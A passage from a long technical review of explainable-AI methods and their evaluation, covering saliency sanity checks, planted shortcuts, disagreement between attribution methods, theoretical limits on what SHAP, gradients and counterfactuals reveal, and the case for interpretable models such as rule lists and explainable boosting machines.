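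Later papers dispute what a failure means. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, observe that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image. A heatmap of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a heatmap of a random network may reasonably do so too, so the two can look alike even if the method works. They therefore built tasks in which the right heatmap was known and differed from what a random network would produce. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks. In the espresso example, it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network and both photographs for a random one.

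Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the test favours noisy heatmaps. It counts a low similarity between the heatmaps from before and after randomisation as success, and two noisy heatmaps have almost no similarity. Plain gradients, which are speckled, may owe part of their good score to this. Randomising the layers near the output also leaves the earlier layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, later layers can't either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after randomisation. In networks with connections that skip layers, they found that the scores for 1,000 classes stayed clearly correlated with the original scores when they randomised a single layer. Guided backpropagation also did much better than plain gradients in their own deletion test, which covered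 parts of the image with a blurred copy.

These objections limit the test to ruling out methods. If a method's heatmaps stay the same when every weight is random, on a task where they should change, the method can't help anyone find a fault in the network. A method whose heatmaps do change may still be unfaithful, so it is hard to defend ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change.

### Planting a known shortcut

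Researchers can build a fault into a model so that they know what a correct explanation should show. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks to estimate the age group of a child's bones from X-rays of the hand. They added a hospital's tag to every training image in one age group, so that the network could learn the tag instead of the anatomy. In other versions, the shortcut was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then added the shortcut to images that the network had placed in other groups. They counted a network as faulty if more than 85% of these images switched to the shortcut's group, and as sound only if fewer than 10% switched for every shortcut.

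The table shows results for the hospital tag. The numbers measure how similar two heatmaps look. Adebayo and colleagues treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high.

| Comparison | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network's heatmap of a tagged image, against a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
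| Sound network's heatmap of a tagged image, against a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty and sound networks' heatmaps of an image without a tag | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

All three methods highlighted the tag when the faulty network relied on it, but they also partly highlighted it for the sound network, which didn't use it. With plain gradients, the scores were 0.65 for the faulty network and 0.56 for the sound one, so an engineer who sees a bright tag can't safely conclude that the network uses it. The methods were poor at revealing the blurred background.

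The bottom row is for an engineer who doesn't know about the tag and looks only at ordinary images. For guided backpropagation, the heatmaps of the faulty and sound networks were nearly the same. The lower scores for the other two methods are harder to interpret, because two sound networks trained separately might also produce rather different heatmaps. In any case, a heatmap of an image without a tag cannot point to the tag. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that these methods can confirm a visible shortcut that someone already suspects but are ineffective for finding an unknown one. They reached a similar conclusion in a trial with 200 people. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disagrees in part. It argues that some methods may be effective even for unknown shortcuts, and it proposes a score that can be compared across different kinds of explanation.

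LIME's success with the word "Posting" fits this pattern. The misleading word appeared in the posts that Ribeiro and colleagues examined, and any reader could see that it had nothing to do with religion. Planted shortcuts are also unusually strong and confined to one place or pattern. Faults that arise from real data may be weaker and more spread out, so a method that finds the hospital tag may miss them.

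### Comparing methods with one another

When no correct explanation is known, an analyst may run several methods and see whether they agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always did this and 21 had often run into disagreement. The interviewees paid little attention to the exact numbers, which are on different scales, and cared about which inputs ranked highest, in what order and with which sign.

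Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into six measures. *Feature agreement* is the share of top-ranked inputs that two explanations have in common, and *rank agreement* also requires the inputs to be in the same positions. For applicant A, LIME at its usual width ranks income first and debt second, while the gradient ranks them in the opposite order. For these top two inputs, feature agreement is therefore 100% and rank agreement is 0%.

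They then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four gradient methods, using enough samples that random variation should have had little effect. On a neural network that predicted reoffending from seven facts, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the facts in partly opposite orders for some defendants. Disagreement was generally stronger on credit data with 20 facts. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the position of fewer than one in ten of the top 11 words. For images, LIME's and KernelSHAP's rankings of large regions had a correlation of 0.90, but two gradient methods' rankings of single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

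Disagreement doesn't prove that either method is wrong, because LIME describes how the model treats a neighbourhood of applicants around A, while the gradient describes how it treats A alone. Agreement is also weak evidence that the methods are right. LIME and KernelSHAP both blank out regions and fit a points system to the results, so they may make the same errors. A provider can also make a harmful model's explanations look harmless.

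Data scientists have few good ways to settle such conflicts. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time when it was an option. Participants often chose a method because it had better theory behind it, was newer, or gave an explanation that matched their intuition. Relying on intuition is risky because a faithful explanation of a faulty model ought to look odd. Of the 14 participants who had met disagreements in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five described no way of resolving them, and two measured faithfulness.

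Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners for *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, and 44.1% said they did not know how to check the quality of an explanation. Nearly a quarter either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. The team also used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. By this classification, 56% claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined what their explanations were meant to achieve. These shares are approximate because the language model's answers matched the researchers' in 88% of a sample of just 25.

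### Whether a correct explanation exists

Many researchers attribute this confusion to the lack of a correct answer against which to check explanations. Karimi (2026) argues in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise* that a correct answer does exist, and that it is the causal model of the system. A *structural causal model* consists of a set of variables, an equation for how each depends on its causes, and the probabilities of any outside influences. It determines what the data will look like, what will happen if someone changes a variable, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

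Karimi groups the questions people ask of XAI into six: two about the data, two about how the model works, and two about single decisions. The paper proves that the true causal model answers all six correctly if there are no causal loops or unmeasured common causes, and that any other causal model gets at least one wrong. This conclusion follows almost immediately, because the paper defines a correct answer as the one the true model gives, and the second proof assumes that two different causal models always differ on at least one question. Karimi denies that this makes the result trivial and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier, which statisticians can define exactly but rarely have.

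For questions about a neural network itself, people with access to the weights already have a complete causal model, but it is far too long to read. Karimi therefore calls for research on grouping the small parts into larger variables that people can understand. Questions about the world, such as whether clearing a debt makes A more likely to repay a loan, are hard for a different reason. Researchers have to infer causes from data, and several causal models often fit the same data.

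Moshkovitz and colleagues argue that the right explanation depends on its purpose and its user. They think faithfulness is usually necessary, but that no single test captures it, because deletion, retraining and randomisation each check for something different. A faithful explanation can also be useless. For example, a heatmap may correctly mark a lesion that the radiologist has already found, which doesn't help with the diagnosis. They want researchers to state what task an explanation is for, then check whether an automatic score predicts how well people perform it.

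The two positions are closer than they look. The lender's formula is a complete causal model of the score, so any precise question about the score has one correct answer. But the formula doesn't determine which question A should ask, such as whom to compare A with when measuring the effect of the debt. Karimi concedes that how much causal detail an explanation needs depends on what the user wants to do, and that a simple heatmap may be enough for someone only looking for patterns or signs of bias. A claim of faithfulness is therefore testable only if it specifies the changes whose effects the explanation should predict. For example, an attribution may correctly predict the effect of hiding a word but not the effect of replacing it.

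## What a simplified explanation can and cannot tell its reader

Even a correctly computed explanation can mislead its reader. Applicant B, who has a clean repayment record but neither a steady income nor low debt, scores 30. Suppose again that each of the lender's three facts is true for half of all applicants, independently of the others, so that the average score is 45. B's exact SHAP values are −15 for the lack of a steady income, −5 for high debt and +5 for the clean record. B sees that debt counted against the score and pays off the debt. The score stays at 30, because low debt adds nothing to the score without a steady income.

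The SHAP value of −5 for B's debt is correct. Learning about the debt before the income lowers the average score by 10 points, and learning about it afterwards changes nothing, so the two effects average −5. B treated this average as a forecast, but even a more careful reader couldn't have worked out the right forecast, because other models give B the same score and SHAP values. The table compares two of these models with the lender's formula.

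| Model | B's score now | After clearing the debt | After finding a steady job | After both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 + 20·x1 + 10·x3 + 40·x1·x2 (the lender's) | 30 | 30 | 50 | 90 |
| 20 + 30·x1 + 10·x2 + 10·x3 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| 20 + 10·x1 − 10·x2 + 10·x3 + 80·x1·x2 | 30 | 20 | 40 | 110 |

Clearing the debt leaves B's score unchanged under the first model, raises it under the second and lowers it under the third. A steady job alone gets B past the threshold of 55 only under the second model. B can't tell from the SHAP values which of these models the lender uses.

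### What counts as information

Günther and colleagues, who first published their theory in 2025 and revised it in November 2026, turn this kind of comparison into a general definition. They start with a class of functions F, which contains everything the reader thinks the model might be, such as all decision trees with at most ten levels. Once the reader sees the prediction f(x₀) for a case x₀, the remaining candidates are

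F_predict = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀)}

The explanation E(f, x₀) then rules out every function that would have a different explanation, which leaves

F_explain = {g in F : g(x₀) = f(x₀) and E(g, x₀) = E(f, x₀)}

For B, F_predict contains every candidate that gives B a 30. F_explain contains only those that also have the SHAP values −15, −5 and +5. All three models in the table are in F_explain.

An explanation is *non-trivial* if it rules out at least one function. Repeating the score is perfectly faithful but trivial. A non-trivial explanation may still be worthless if it rules out only a few functions. For example, a decision tree gives the same output everywhere within a leaf, so its slope is 0 at almost every point. Learning that the slope at x₀ is 0 rules out only the trees with a boundary exactly at x₀. Moving such a boundary very slightly produces a tree that is still possible and makes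 the same predictions for almost everyone.

Günther and colleagues therefore ask for more. They draw a random sample S of further cases and consider every combination of predictions that the functions in F_predict could give for them. An explanation is *informative* if there is some chance that the functions in F_explain cannot produce all of these combinations:

P(F_explain on S is strictly smaller than F_predict on S) > 0

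This standard is easy to meet. B's SHAP values meet it if the reader knows that the model uses three yes-or-no facts. The values add up to −15, so the average score must be 45. Anyone who knew seven of the eight possible scores could then work out the last one, but that does not help B. Günther and colleagues say that informativeness is necessary for a useful explanation but far from sufficient.

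### Why one slope reveals so little

Suppose a different lender's model approves applicants who score at least 55. It gives an applicant with an income of £40,000 a score of 50, with a slope of 1 point per £1,000. That slope describes the model only at £40,000, so the applicant cannot conclude from it that earning £5,000 more would be enough. The score could level off or fall just above £40,000.

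To prove that the slope is uninformative, Günther and colleagues take any other function g that gives this applicant a 50, and any finite list of other incomes. They choose an interval around £40,000 narrow enough to exclude every listed income. Then they build a function that equals the real model in the middle of the interval, equals g outside it, and changes smoothly from one to the other in between. This function has the real model's slope at £40,000 and g's predictions for every income on the list. Since g was arbitrary, the slope rules out no combination of predictions for those incomes.

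The argument holds even if the reader knows that the model is almost a straight line. A ripple 0.01 points high that repeats about every £6 would be too small to notice in the scores, but it could change the slope by up to 10 points per £1,000 in either direction. Knowing a limit on the steepness doesn't help, because the slope could still go from one end of the allowed range to the other within a tiny change in income.

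A limit on curvature, meaning how fast the slope can change, does help. Suppose the applicant knows that the slope changes by at most 0.05 points per £1,000 for each additional £1,000 of income. By ordinary calculus, the score after a rise of h thousand pounds must then satisfy

50 + h − 0.025·h² ≤ score ≤ 50 + h + 0.025·h²

A rise of £5,000 gives a score between 54.4 and 55.6, so approval is uncertain. A rise of £10,000 gives a score of at least 57.5. Any rise from £6,000 to £34,000 is certain to be enough, and the applicant could not have worked this out from the slope alone.

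### The same pattern in other methods

Günther and colleagues prove similar pairs of results for four common methods, assuming tabular data and explanations computed without error.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the model is known to be |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | any differentiable function, even with limited steepness | a function with limited steepness and limited curvature |
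| SHAP (independent averaging) | a decision tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with precision below 100% | a tree of any depth | a tree of limited depth |
| Anchor with 100% precision | – | a tree of any depth |
| Weak counterfactual (any input with a different output) | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function | a tree of limited depth |
| Strong counterfactual (the nearest such input) | – | a tree of any depth, or any continuous function |

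With numerical inputs, SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact value with the person whose prediction is being explained. A tree of unlimited depth can put each sampled case in a leaf small enough to exclude all of that person's exact values. It can then make any predictions for the sample without changing the person's SHAP values. A tree with K levels has at most 2^K leaves, so it cannot isolate every case in a large enough sample. SHAP values can also fail to determine predictions for other people in models that add up a separate function of each input, which should suit SHAP best. SHAP correctly measures each function's contribution to the person's prediction, but the function for income could still jump just above that person's income.

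An anchor with 97% precision can have exceptions anywhere within its rule, so the rule gives the model's output for every case it covers only if its precision is 100%. A weak counterfactual gives the output at one other point. A strong counterfactual also guarantees that every case closer to the original input has the original output. Günther and colleagues' doubts about counterfactuals therefore apply only to the weak kind, which is the kind practical search methods produce.

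Collecting more explanations doesn't solve the problem. Günther and colleagues prove that the results showing explanations to be uninformative still hold for any finite number of them (for anchors, if the rules don't overlap). This casts doubt on the common practice of averaging many people's SHAP values to describe a whole model.

These results concern only what a reader can conclude with certainty. Training is unlikely to produce a function that matches an explanation on a tiny patch and behaves differently all around it, so a slope may be a good guide to many real models. Günther and colleagues accept that uninformative explanations can help engineers find bugs, since an engineer can check each suspicion, and they leave the study of merely probable conclusions to future work. The positive results are also weaker than they sound. The proof that SHAP is informative for trees with 20 levels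 uses a sample of more than 1,048,576 points, the maximum number of leaves in such a tree.

They conjecture that a model can have useful local explanations for all cases only if the model is already simple. In their theorems, a 20-level tree and a large neural network with limited curvature both count as restricted. Nobody could read either one, so a model can be simple in this sense and still need explanations.

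### What "no better than guessing" means

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues reach a similar conclusion and also test it on trained networks. Their theorem covers every attribution method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and integrated gradients. *Completeness* means that the attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output for a comparison group. *Linearity* here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, each input's attribution depends only on that input's function.

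The theorem also makes two assumptions. The first is that the input can vary continuously around the person's value, and that the comparison group includes values outside the range the reader is asking about. The second is that the model comes from a class flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with straight-line pieces outside it, which neural networks of moderate size can do. Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the person's value and any attribution value, some model has both. The three models in B's table are a small example.

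Now imagine a reader who has to decide from the attributions whether increasing an input raises or lowers the output. *Sensitivity* is the reader's chance of being right when it raises the output, and *specificity* is the chance of being right when it lowers it, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "raises" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3, so guessing already reaches this limit. B's case shows the reason for the limit. Lower debt raises B's score under the second model and lowers it under the third, but the SHAP values are identical, so anyone who relies on them alone must answer both cases in the same way.

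The theorem therefore means that nobody can guarantee attributions will be right more than half the time across all the models in the class, not that they are wrong half the time. Readers commonly infer that increasing an input with a positive attribution would raise the output, and that the model ignores an input with an attribution of zero. Neither inference is guaranteed to be correct. Liu and colleagues made the second one in 2021, when they concluded that cancer-trial entry criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the measured survival benefit.

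Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They shifted one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions had indicated which way the output would move, or whether it would react strongly. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did on images. The image tests changed single pixels, which may hardly matter to a network, so the tabular results are more informative. SHAP's failures on tabular data are understandable, because it compares a person with a whole population and the test measured the effect of small changes to that person. But users often ask about such changes.

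Bilodeau and colleagues propose querying the model directly. One query would have shown that clearing the debt leaves B at 30. Questions about many inputs at once require more queries. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether changes of up to 5% in some inputs can move a model's output by more than 1%, and knows that the output never changes faster than the inputs. According to their formula, five random queries give a better than 90% chance of detecting such an effect for one input, while a watermark of ten pixels requires roughly 20,000.

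### The case for leaving things out

An explanation can be useful because it leaves out detail. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, defends methods like LIME against critics who say they produce only "ersatz understanding". The critics point out that a surrogate model works differently from the black box it explains and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher accepts both points but denies that the conclusion follows, because many successful scientific models have the same two features.

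The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they never interacted. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature their interactions barely affect the relationship between pressure, volume and temperature. Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods *idealisations*. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, gives the example of the London Underground map, which shows winding tunnels as neat lines. Passengers can easily see where to change trains, but they would be wrong to judge walking distances from it.

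Fleisher identifies three benefits of idealisation and finds all of them in LIME. Its points system is simple enough to follow. Setting an input's points to zero, or greying out part of a photograph, shows what made no important difference. And LIME tests only small changes, which reveals a pattern that larger changes would obscure. An engineer who sees that a wolf detector relies on snow has learned something true and useful, even though the network doesn't calculate a weighted sum of image patches. Suzuki and Wang, who also defend partial explanations, advise regulators to assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

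Fleisher's argument shows only that an unfaithful explanation can provide understanding. He concedes that XAI methods often disagree and that people can manipulate some of them, so successful uses may be rare now. He answers remaining doubts by arguing that users should judge these methods as scientists judge other models, by whether they predict well. B's lender could easily apply that standard, since it can query its model as often as it likes.

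### When an omission misleads

Sullivan accepts that an explanation can contain falsehoods and asks which ones are acceptable. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution that, to save computation, let nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. Unlike the gas law's distortion, which barely affects the result, this simplification made the model attribute too much of the pollution to farms. RIVM later removed it.

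Sullivan turns this contrast into an *elimination test*. An explanation passes if removing any of the inputs it treats as irrelevant leaves the black box's decision unchanged. Suppose the lender tells B only that it refused the loan because B lacks a steady income. Without a steady income, B's score is 20 or 30 whatever B's debt and record are, so the lender refuses either way and the explanation passes. But if B takes the explanation as advice and finds a steady job, the score rises only to 50 and the lender refuses again. B also needs to deal with the debt, even though it was irrelevant to why the lender first refused.

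LIME has the same difficulty. With a very narrow neighbourhood around B, it gives low debt 0 points, which is right for someone who changes only the debt. Someone who finds a job and keeps ignoring the debt would be making a serious mistake, because low debt is worth 40 points once they have a job.

Sullivan wants anyone who offers an explanation to decide first what it is for. A list of steps an applicant could take to get a different decision may leave out the main reason for the original one, for example if that reason was the applicant's race, which the applicant can't change. Sullivan considers this omission legitimate only if the applicant knows that the list is advice and doesn't explain the decision.

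Sullivan judges that LIME, SHAP and counterfactual methods often fail to meet these standards. Some of the evidence is indirect. In one comparison, the best method agreed with the black box only about 85% of the time. Other researchers have built models whose LIME and SHAP explanations hide the most important input. Sullivan knew of no experiment that applied the elimination test itself, although the sufficiency measure in deletion tests is close to it.

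Physicists also know at what pressures and temperatures the gas law stops working, and they can add correction terms to check how small the error is. Someone who receives a list of points from LIME usually doesn't know where the explanation stops working or how large its error is.

### What to add to an explanation

A counterfactual is more useful if the reader also knows a limit on how quickly the model's score can change. Suppose an applicant needs 55 points, and a counterfactual shows that they would score 58 with an income of £45,000. If the applicant also knows that the score never changes by more than 0.5 points per £1,000 of income, they can conclude that any income within £6,000 of £45,000 is enough, other things being equal. Without the score of 58, they would know only that £45,000 itself is enough. The developers may have to build such a limit into the model during training, because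 a few queries cannot establish it.

An explanation can also state the range of inputs for which it is valid. *Guarantee Regions for Local Explanations* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2024) describes a method that uses anchors to find an interval for each input within which a surrogate matches the black box. Together, the intervals form a region that tends to be much smaller when the explanation is misleading, so its size can alert the reader. LIME's earlier explanation of applicant A, 13.6 + 28·x1 + 32·x2 + 10·x3, gives the wrong decision for some people without a steady income. Adding "only for applicants with a steady income" limits it to cases where it always gives the right decision and is never more than 6.4 points off.

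Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues (2024), in *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification*, look for the largest box around a case in which an explanation stays above a chosen level of faithfulness. Their algorithm tests a box with random queries, enlarges it if it finds no violation and shrinks it if it finds one. If the explanation fails badly in a share p of the box, then Q random queries all miss the failure with a probability of at most

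exp(−Q·p)

If an exception to a simplified explanation covers 1% of the inputs being sampled, 500 random queries will miss it less than 1% of the time, but if it covers only 0.01%, they will miss it about 95% of the time. Dhurandhar and colleagues make exceptions easier to find by concentrating queries where the explanation fits worst, but a method that can only query the model cannot rule out every exception.

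Many users can accept a small risk that an explanation is wrong. If an analyst tests an explanation on 3,000 applicants chosen at random from the stated range and finds no errors, the analyst can be 95% confident that it fails for fewer than about one in 1,000 applicants in that range. This holds for any model, however complicated, as long as future applicants resemble those in the test. The explanation could still be wrong for a particular applicant, because the error rate describes applicants in general.

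The lender has an easier way to help B, because B's questions concern only a few specific changes. Next to the SHAP values, it could write that clearing the debt alone would leave the score at 30, a steady job alone would raise it to 50, and both together would raise it to 90. Finding these numbers takes three queries.

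## Models simple enough to be read directly

The lender has to query its model to answer B's questions only because nobody can read the model. If the formula were written out, B could work out all three answers by hand. Some researchers therefore advise organisations to train an interpretable model from the start, so that the model itself serves as the explanation. How much accuracy they lose by doing this depends mostly on the kind of data.

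### Rule lists and scoring systems

A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules. The reader goes down the list and stops at the first rule that applies. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (journal version 2019), gives a complete example that predicts whether someone will be arrested within two years:

| Step | Condition | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
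| 1 | Male and aged 18 to 20 | arrest |
| 2 | Aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences | arrest |
| 3 | More than three prior offences | arrest |
| 4 | Everyone else | no arrest |

A 30-year-old with two prior offences reaches the last line, and anyone can see that two more offences would change the prediction.

An algorithm called CORELS produced this list from court data in Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list that minimises

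(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce the error by at least one percentage point to be worth adding. In the lender's case, "refuse everyone" is wrong for two of the eight kinds of applicant and scores 0.25. Adding the rule "if steady income and low debt, approve" removes all the errors and lowers the score to 0.01. A second rule would only raise the score, because there are no errors left to remove.

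Older algorithms add whichever condition looks best at each step, and Rudin notes that they may use 200 conditions when five would be enough. CORELS finds the best possible list. Trying every list would take far too long, so it uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists at once. For example, once the search has found a list that scores 0.30, no list of 30 or more rules can beat it, because the formula's penalty for size alone would be at least 0.30. The Broward search took less than a minute.

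A *scoring system* gives each fact a whole number of points, which a person can add up by hand. Physicians have devised hundreds of them. The RiskSLIM algorithm learns the points from data, allowing only whole numbers from −10 to 10 and penalising every fact it uses. One of its models estimates the risk that someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. Four facts add a point each, including two or more prior arrests and release between the ages of 18 and 24. Release at 40 or older takes a point away. The estimated risk is 1/(1 + e^(1 − score)), so it rises from 11.9% at −1 point to 50% at 1 point and 95.3% at 4.

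### Generalised additive models

A *generalised additive model* (GAM) gives each input a curve instead of a fixed number of points:

g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

E[y] is the predicted average or probability, g converts it to a scale on which contributions can be added, and β₀ is a starting value. Each f_j can be plotted as a curve, such as risk against age. The optional last sum covers pairs of inputs, and software can draw each pair's contribution as a coloured grid. Without pairs, the GAM that comes closest to the lender's scores is the earlier surrogate that gave A a 60. With one pair, income and debt, a GAM matches every score, because the lender's formula already has this form.

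*Explainable boosting machines* (EBMs) are GAMs made of very small decision trees. The training method, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used on hospital data, works roughly as follows:

1. Start with flat curves, so that everyone gets the same prediction.
2. Fit a small tree to the remaining errors using one input only, and add a fraction of it to that input's curve.
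3. Do the same for the next input, and go round all the inputs many times.
4. Rank the pairs of inputs by how much of the remaining error each could remove, and add the best few.
5. Repeat everything on random resamples of the data and average the results.

The finished model may contain thousands of trees, but the trees for each input add up to a single curve. A black box can help with step 4. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses a large pretrained model to choose the pairs, and the readable model then makes the predictions.

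### The asthma patients

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared ways to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks did best, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which adds up weighted inputs. (The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing gives 0.5.) The project still chose logistic regression for use on patients.

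Caruana and colleagues explain that another method in the comparison had produced readable rules, one of which was that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. Caruana (2017) adds that people with asthma tend to seek care sooner. A hospital that followed the rule would have sent these patients home without the treatment that had been keeping them alive.

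The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew ways to correct it, such as removing the asthma input, but they couldn't tell what other similar patterns the networks contained. The logistic regression model had learned it too, but they could correct that model by changing one weight.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GAM with pairs on 9,847 of the project's patients and tested it on another 4,352. The graph for asthma again showed a lower risk, as did those for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The researchers suspected that early or aggressive treatment also explained the latter two results. The rules from the 1990s had not revealed the chest pain pattern, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk at a meeting of the American Association for the Advancement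 of Science. An expert can delete or redraw such a graph without retraining the model.

The readable model had an AUC of 0.858, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The comparison left out neural networks, which in the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, slightly more than the readable model did.

The case is good evidence that reading a model can expose a dangerous pattern that improves its score on an accuracy test. It is weaker evidence against post-hoc methods. An analyst could have switched the asthma input to the neural network on and off and seen the predicted risk fall, but would have had to do the same for every other input and for many combinations. Deleting the asthma graph from the readable model may also leave part of the pattern in place, if the model learned to attribute some of the benefit of intensive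 care to a related input such as wheezing.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin argues that for decisions about matters such as bail, parole and medical treatment, organisations should use interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. The argument rests on five premises:

1. Black boxes are often no more accurate, especially on tables with meaningful columns.
2. Post-hoc explanations are not completely faithful. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong for one person in ten.
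3. Even a correct explanation may leave out too much. The heatmaps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" can look almost the same on one photograph of a dog.
4. People cannot easily combine a black box's output with facts that the model lacks.
5. A complicated system with an explanation attached gives people more opportunities to make mistakes.

Several of Rudin's examples involve COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to assess the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple surrogate to its scores, found that race helped to predict them, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that a surrogate can reproduce a model's outputs using inputs the model never uses, since race is correlated with age and criminal history. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, and some judges may not know this. It needs more than 130 entries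 per person, so if staff have an independent 1% chance of mistyping each one, 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

The last two premises have little to do with opacity. Typing errors would also affect a readable model with 130 inputs, and a court could publish a list of the inputs to a black box. The argument therefore depends heavily on the first premise. If the black box were much more accurate, a hospital would have to weigh the patients saved by that accuracy against the harm done by poor explanations.

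To support the first premise, Rudin reports that the rule list above has similar true and false positive rates to COMPAS on the Broward data. This is a strong argument against buying COMPAS but weak evidence about machine learning, because experts designed COMPAS by hand, and Rudin thinks it would count as interpretable if its owner published it. Rudin also cites better evidence from studies that found standard and interpretable learning methods about equally accurate at predicting reoffending. In a 2018 contest run by the credit-scoring company FICO, the organisers asked for a black box with explanations, but interpretable models performed just as well and an additive model won a prize.

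Rudin adds that interpretability can raise accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of one another on a fixed dataset. The larger gains came from reading the results, finding errors in the data and correcting them.

She proposes that the law should forbid black-box models for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. A milder version would only require organisations to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

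### Why a simple, accurate model might exist

Rudin's explanation for these results uses the *Rashomon set*, which contains every model that is nearly as accurate as the best one:

R(ε) = {f in F : error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε}

Limited data can rarely single out one model, so many different models in the class under consideration come within an accepted margin of the best accuracy. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes some that a simple model can approximate closely, and that simple model will then be nearly as accurate as the best.

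In the lender's case, suppose the eight kinds of applicant are equally common and the lender's decisions are correct. There are 256 possible policies for approving or refusing the eight kinds, and only one makes no errors. If the lender accepts errors on up to a quarter of applicants, 37 policies qualify. Two of them, "approve anyone with a steady income" and "approve anyone with low debt", use a single fact each. But "refuse everyone" also qualifies, so a simple model can stay within the error limit and still be useless to the lender.

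Rudin hypothesizes that when many models predict about equally well, at least one is likely to be simple enough to read. In support, she notes that very different algorithms often perform alike. The hypothesis is most plausible when chance greatly affects the outcome, as with rearrest, because the data then cannot distinguish between the good models. With plenty of data and little noise, the set of good models shrinks and may contain no readable ones. Models in a large set can also give different results for the same person, so one might approve an applicant whom another rejects. Rudin sees the choice of models as an advantage because experts can pick the one that makes most sense to them, but an applicant rejected under that model might object.

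### Accuracy on tables in 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons only partly support Rudin's first premise. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, tested seven kinds of GAM against seven common machine-learning models on 20 datasets and found no strict trade-off. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets but included no black-box models. EBMs did best, and *symbolic regression*, which searches for a short formula, came close behind when the task was to predict a number.

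The choice of readable model matters a great deal. *XNNTab* (2025) reports scores between 0 and 1 on seven datasets. On one dataset, logistic regression was only 0.015 behind XGBoost, a popular black box made of many decision trees. On another, logistic regression was 0.616 behind XGBoost, while a single decision tree was 0.042 behind.

The broadest evidence comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard that uses 51 datasets selected by hand from 1,053 candidates. The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, as in chess, so a model rated 400 points above another should do better on about 91% of datasets. The table gives results from *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, November 2026). The last column shows the average percentage by which the best method's error on each dataset is below the model's.

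| Model | Readable | Elo, all 51 datasets | Elo, 38 classification | Elo, 13 regression | Error reduction by the best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | no | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |
| TabPFN-3.5 | no | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 | 7.6% |
| LightGBM, tuned | no | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 17.1% |
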